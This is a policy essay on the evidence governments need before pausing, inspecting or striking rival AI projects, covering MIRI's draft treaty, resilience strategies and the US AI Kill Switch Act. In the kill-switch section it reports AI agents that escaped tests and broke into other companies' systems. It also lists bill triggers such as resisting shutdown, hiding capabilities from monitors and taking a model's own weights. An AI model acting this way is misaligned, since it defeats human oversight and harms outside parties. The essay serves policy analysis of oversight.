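If a government becomes convinced that a rival will be able to deploy very advanced AI within two years, it can accept this, seek an agreement before the deployment, or threaten coercion. Acceptance has a precedent, since the United States let the Soviet Union build atomic and then hydrogen bombs without attacking. Coercion can begin with sanctions, such as cutting the rival off from chips and rented computing power, and escalate to covert sabotage and then open strikes. Each step may lead to the next if the rival refuses to give way.

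Even a government that is 75 percent sure of danger should prefer the pause in the example to the strike, by 28 to 25. The terms of an agreement would depend on which danger the government fears. If it fears that humanity will lose control of AI, it needs the rival to show that the system is safe before using it. If it fears domination, proof of safety does not help, and it needs limits on how the rival will use the system. Advance notice of large training runs would help in both cases. The two states could also install hardware that will not start such a run without permission from both, much as nuclear weapons have locks that need an authorized code. Nobody has yet shown that such controls would be secure enough for rivals to rely on.

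CNAS recommends preparing for several of these possibilities at once. It wants the United States to open diplomatic channels with China, but also to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stealing the technology could restore the balance of power without destroying anything, so it is a milder response to the danger of dominance than a strike. But it is a poor response to the danger of losing control of AI, because two countries would then have the same unsafe system.

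CNAS also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and when leading systems pass important performance thresholds. Better tracking could reduce both false alarms and missed threats if the measurements distinguish dangerous projects from capable but harmless ones. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owners would still have to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost, and would sometimes fail. So the fact that a system has passed a performance threshold may not be enough reason to stop it.

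The scenario exercise that CNAS proposes could show officials how confident they would need to be before acting. Two teams with the same evidence might find that one would strike at 30 percent confidence that the threat is real and the other at 80. But if every scenario features a real Chinese AGI project, the participants can never raise a false alarm, and the exercise will train them to act. The organizers could avoid this by making the project harmless in some rounds and not telling the players which.

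### Making a missed threat less harmful

Another approach is to reduce the damage from a threat that nobody stops. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

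Mazarr has a similar plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, although he admits that promises alone would not remove mistrust. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare the whole society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. The preparations include stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, and practice in operating when systems fail.

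Resilience raises the amount of evidence the government should require before acting, without changing the accuracy of a warning method. If resilience halved the loss from a dangerous project to 50, the threshold would rise to 2 percent for an inspection, 10 percent for a pause and 67 percent for a strike. The strike would never be better than the pause. The government would leave more dangerous projects alone and attack fewer harmless ones, but each missed threat would do less harm. Resilience would also help without the government having to identify which of the 100 projects was dangerous.

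The benefit of resilience depends on the kind of danger. Backup systems and better defenses could limit the damage from a cyberattack or give a country time to respond to a new weapon. They would do much less against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, and recovery would be impossible if the result were extinction. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, but its emphasis on resilience fits his expectation of gradual progress. Someone who expects AI to improve itself within weeks has less reason to rely on resilience.

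The proposals also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could destroy it in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. If harmless projects followed Mazarr's advice, hardening would no longer be much of a warning sign, and inspectors would have more trouble finding the dangerous projects.

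### The standard of evidence in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets limits that outsiders could check. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility.

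These limits are deliberately low. By the paper's estimates, developers used about four times the banned amount of computing to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that has not caused a catastrophe. The treaty would therefore stop many harmless training runs. The paper's reason for allowing this is that nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. Limits this low can be a reasonable standard for a pause, since a pause in the example is worthwhile even at a 5 percent chance of danger.

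A treaty would also make some evidence more informative. Today, both harmless companies and dangerous projects buy many chips. Under the treaty, a harmless company could register its chips and continue permitted work, so a hidden cluster would be much more suspicious. If 60 percent of dangerous projects and 2 percent of harmless ones hid their chips, finding a hidden cluster would raise the probability that a project is dangerous from 2 to 38 percent.

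*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorization, the parties are to assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. They then don't have to argue about the developer's intentions, which they could rarely establish. But they would also be treating a careless company, or a university that miscounted its chips, like a secret weapons program. The assumption could do great harm if it were used to justify bombing, though it would do little if it only prompted an inspection.

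Both versions let a state take "Protective Actions", such as airstrikes, when there is "credible evidence" that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. An executive council reviews the action and, if it finds the action unjustified, can call for sanctions on the attacker or require the attacker to give up AI hardware.

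The standard for an inspection is "credible information", which sounds almost the same as the standard for force. In the example, an inspection is worthwhile at a probability of 1 percent, while a strike needs at least 33 percent, or 90 percent if a pause is possible. The treaty partly accounts for this gap by requiring other measures to be tried before force. But neither standard specifies a probability, so one government might consider a report credible at 20 percent and another only at 80.

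The voting rules are stranger. In the later version, every member of the executive council has to agree to an inspection, the mildest step. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. (The earlier version requires only a majority of a 15-member council.) A Protective Action, the most dangerous step, needs no vote beforehand, so whichever government is most alarmed can take it alone. By the reasoning about joint decisions in the previous section, these rules invite both missed threats and false alarms. The draft's commentary says that no agreement could stop a state from defending itself as it saw fit. That is probably true, but the treaty could still withhold its approval from a state that acted without a vote.

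The parties would also agree not to retaliate against proper Protective Actions. If this reduced the chance of war from 20 to 5 percent, a strike would become better than a pause once the probability that the threat was real passed 30 percent, instead of 90. A lower risk of war is a benefit, but a government that relied on the promise would act on much weaker evidence, and countries outside the treaty would not have made the promise.

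MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement says that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. People who share this view will worry less about false alarms, because their main doubt is whether a project is heading for superintelligence and how close it is. For anyone less pessimistic, the same "credible evidence" would mean a lower probability of danger.

### Shutdown orders at home

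On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order a company to shut down an AI system. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill came days after OpenAI said one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, another AI company.

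Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), says the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the US House of Representatives, is narrower. The secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident *has occurred*. Any of these would count:

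- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

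Waiting for an incident protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it makes the emergency power useless against a system whose first incident is an irreversible catastrophe. The bill works best if smaller incidents first reveal that a system is dangerous, as may already have happened with some systems. But the last item on the list is broad. An AI agent that disobeyed an instruction while managing a hospital's records might qualify, even if it threatened nobody outside the hospital.

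The list excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during other structured testing. Without that exception, a company would risk a shutdown whenever it found dangerous behavior, which would give it a reason not to look. But the exception also means that the strongest early evidence of danger cannot trigger an order. The OpenAI incident is a borderline case because it began in a test but affected another company's computers. Biddle mentions that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins at other companies during internal testing, so the question could come up often. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a court might decide that a test no longer qualifies once the agent escapes that environment. Congress could settle the question by writing that rule into the bill.

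The bill would initially apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that made at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such technology to others. It would not cover a secret government project or a rich start-up that had not yet sold anything. The secretary would update these definitions every year and could perhaps expand them to include such cases.

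An order has to be proportionate to the incident. Before setting rules for companies, the secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a range of milder measures, including slowing the system down, disabling one capability or switching users to an earlier version. A false alarm might then leave users without one feature for a few days.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but in the meantime it would have to obey or face fines of up to $20 million a day. Acting first and reviewing later makes sense here because the company must preserve the model's weights and records. If the order was a mistake, the company can restart the system, and investigators can study what happened. A missile strike may destroy both the project and the evidence, so a review is of little use unless it happens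 before the strike.

### Standards of proof and independent review

Courts demand stronger proof for more severe consequences. In the United States, a plaintiff in most civil cases has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A government could set similar standards for acting against AI projects, preferably stated as probabilities, since officials interpret words such as "credible" so differently. It could also require that the evidence for a strike come from at least two independent sources, and that someone check the original material behind each.

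Stating the standard in advance makes it harder for officials to lower it in a crisis. But Stern and Wiener warn that a government should not let an analysis bind it when its opponent can adapt. If a rival knew that the United States would never act on an estimate below 90 percent, it could hide just enough evidence to keep the estimate at 80. A government might therefore publish the kinds of evidence it requires but keep the exact numbers secret, though its own reviewers would still need to know them.

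Stern and Wiener model their proposed review office on a White House office that can send back unsatisfactory regulations. They suggest several places to put the new office, including the National Security Council, and also suggest a similar expert staff for the UN Security Council. The reviewers should be independent of the agencies whose plans they judge. Their reports could stay secret, although some openness would probably make them more rigorous.

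Review takes time, but Stern and Wiener argue that a hasty mistake can waste far more of it, and that analysts can study likely scenarios in advance and update that work when a crisis comes. They add that the Bush administration spent months on diplomacy before invading Iraq, which left time for a proper analysis. They accept that a review should be shorter when a decision is urgent and more demanding when a mistake would do more harm. A decision about striking an AI project may be urgent, and a mistake could do serious harm, which is a good reason to do most of the analysis beforehand.

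The running example shows how much delay a review can justify. Suppose two alarms have raised the probability of danger to 62 percent and no pause is available. Reviewers would reject half of the false alarms but also 5 percent of the real ones. An instant review would raise the expected gain from 17.4 to 19.9. The review would stop being worthwhile if the delay reduced the strike's effectiveness from 0.6 to below about 0.56. A review of this quality should therefore take days if the owner is copying the model, but could take months if nothing is changing.

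### A channel for explaining incidents

Sometimes the quickest way to check an alarm is to ask the other side. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.)

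The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war.

An AI channel could do the same for an accident. If Chinese AI agents escaped and began attacking American networks, Beijing could tell Washington it had not ordered the attack, and could help stop it. Both governments would have reason to cooperate, since neither wants to lose control of AI or fight over a malfunction.

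A channel is harder to use for judging a project that looks dangerous, because an owner with something to hide will also say that all is well, so a bare denial is weak evidence. The channel is more useful if the owner can offer something to check, such as computing records or a visit. Suppose the probability of danger is 62 percent, and 80 percent of harmless owners but only 20 percent of dangerous ones would make such an offer. An offer would lower the probability to 29 percent, and a refusal would raise it to 87 percent. If half of the harmless owners refused in order to protect their secrets, an offer would lower the probability only to 40 percent, and a refusal would raise it only to 73 percent. Inspection methods that protect owners' secrets would therefore make both offers and refusals more informative.
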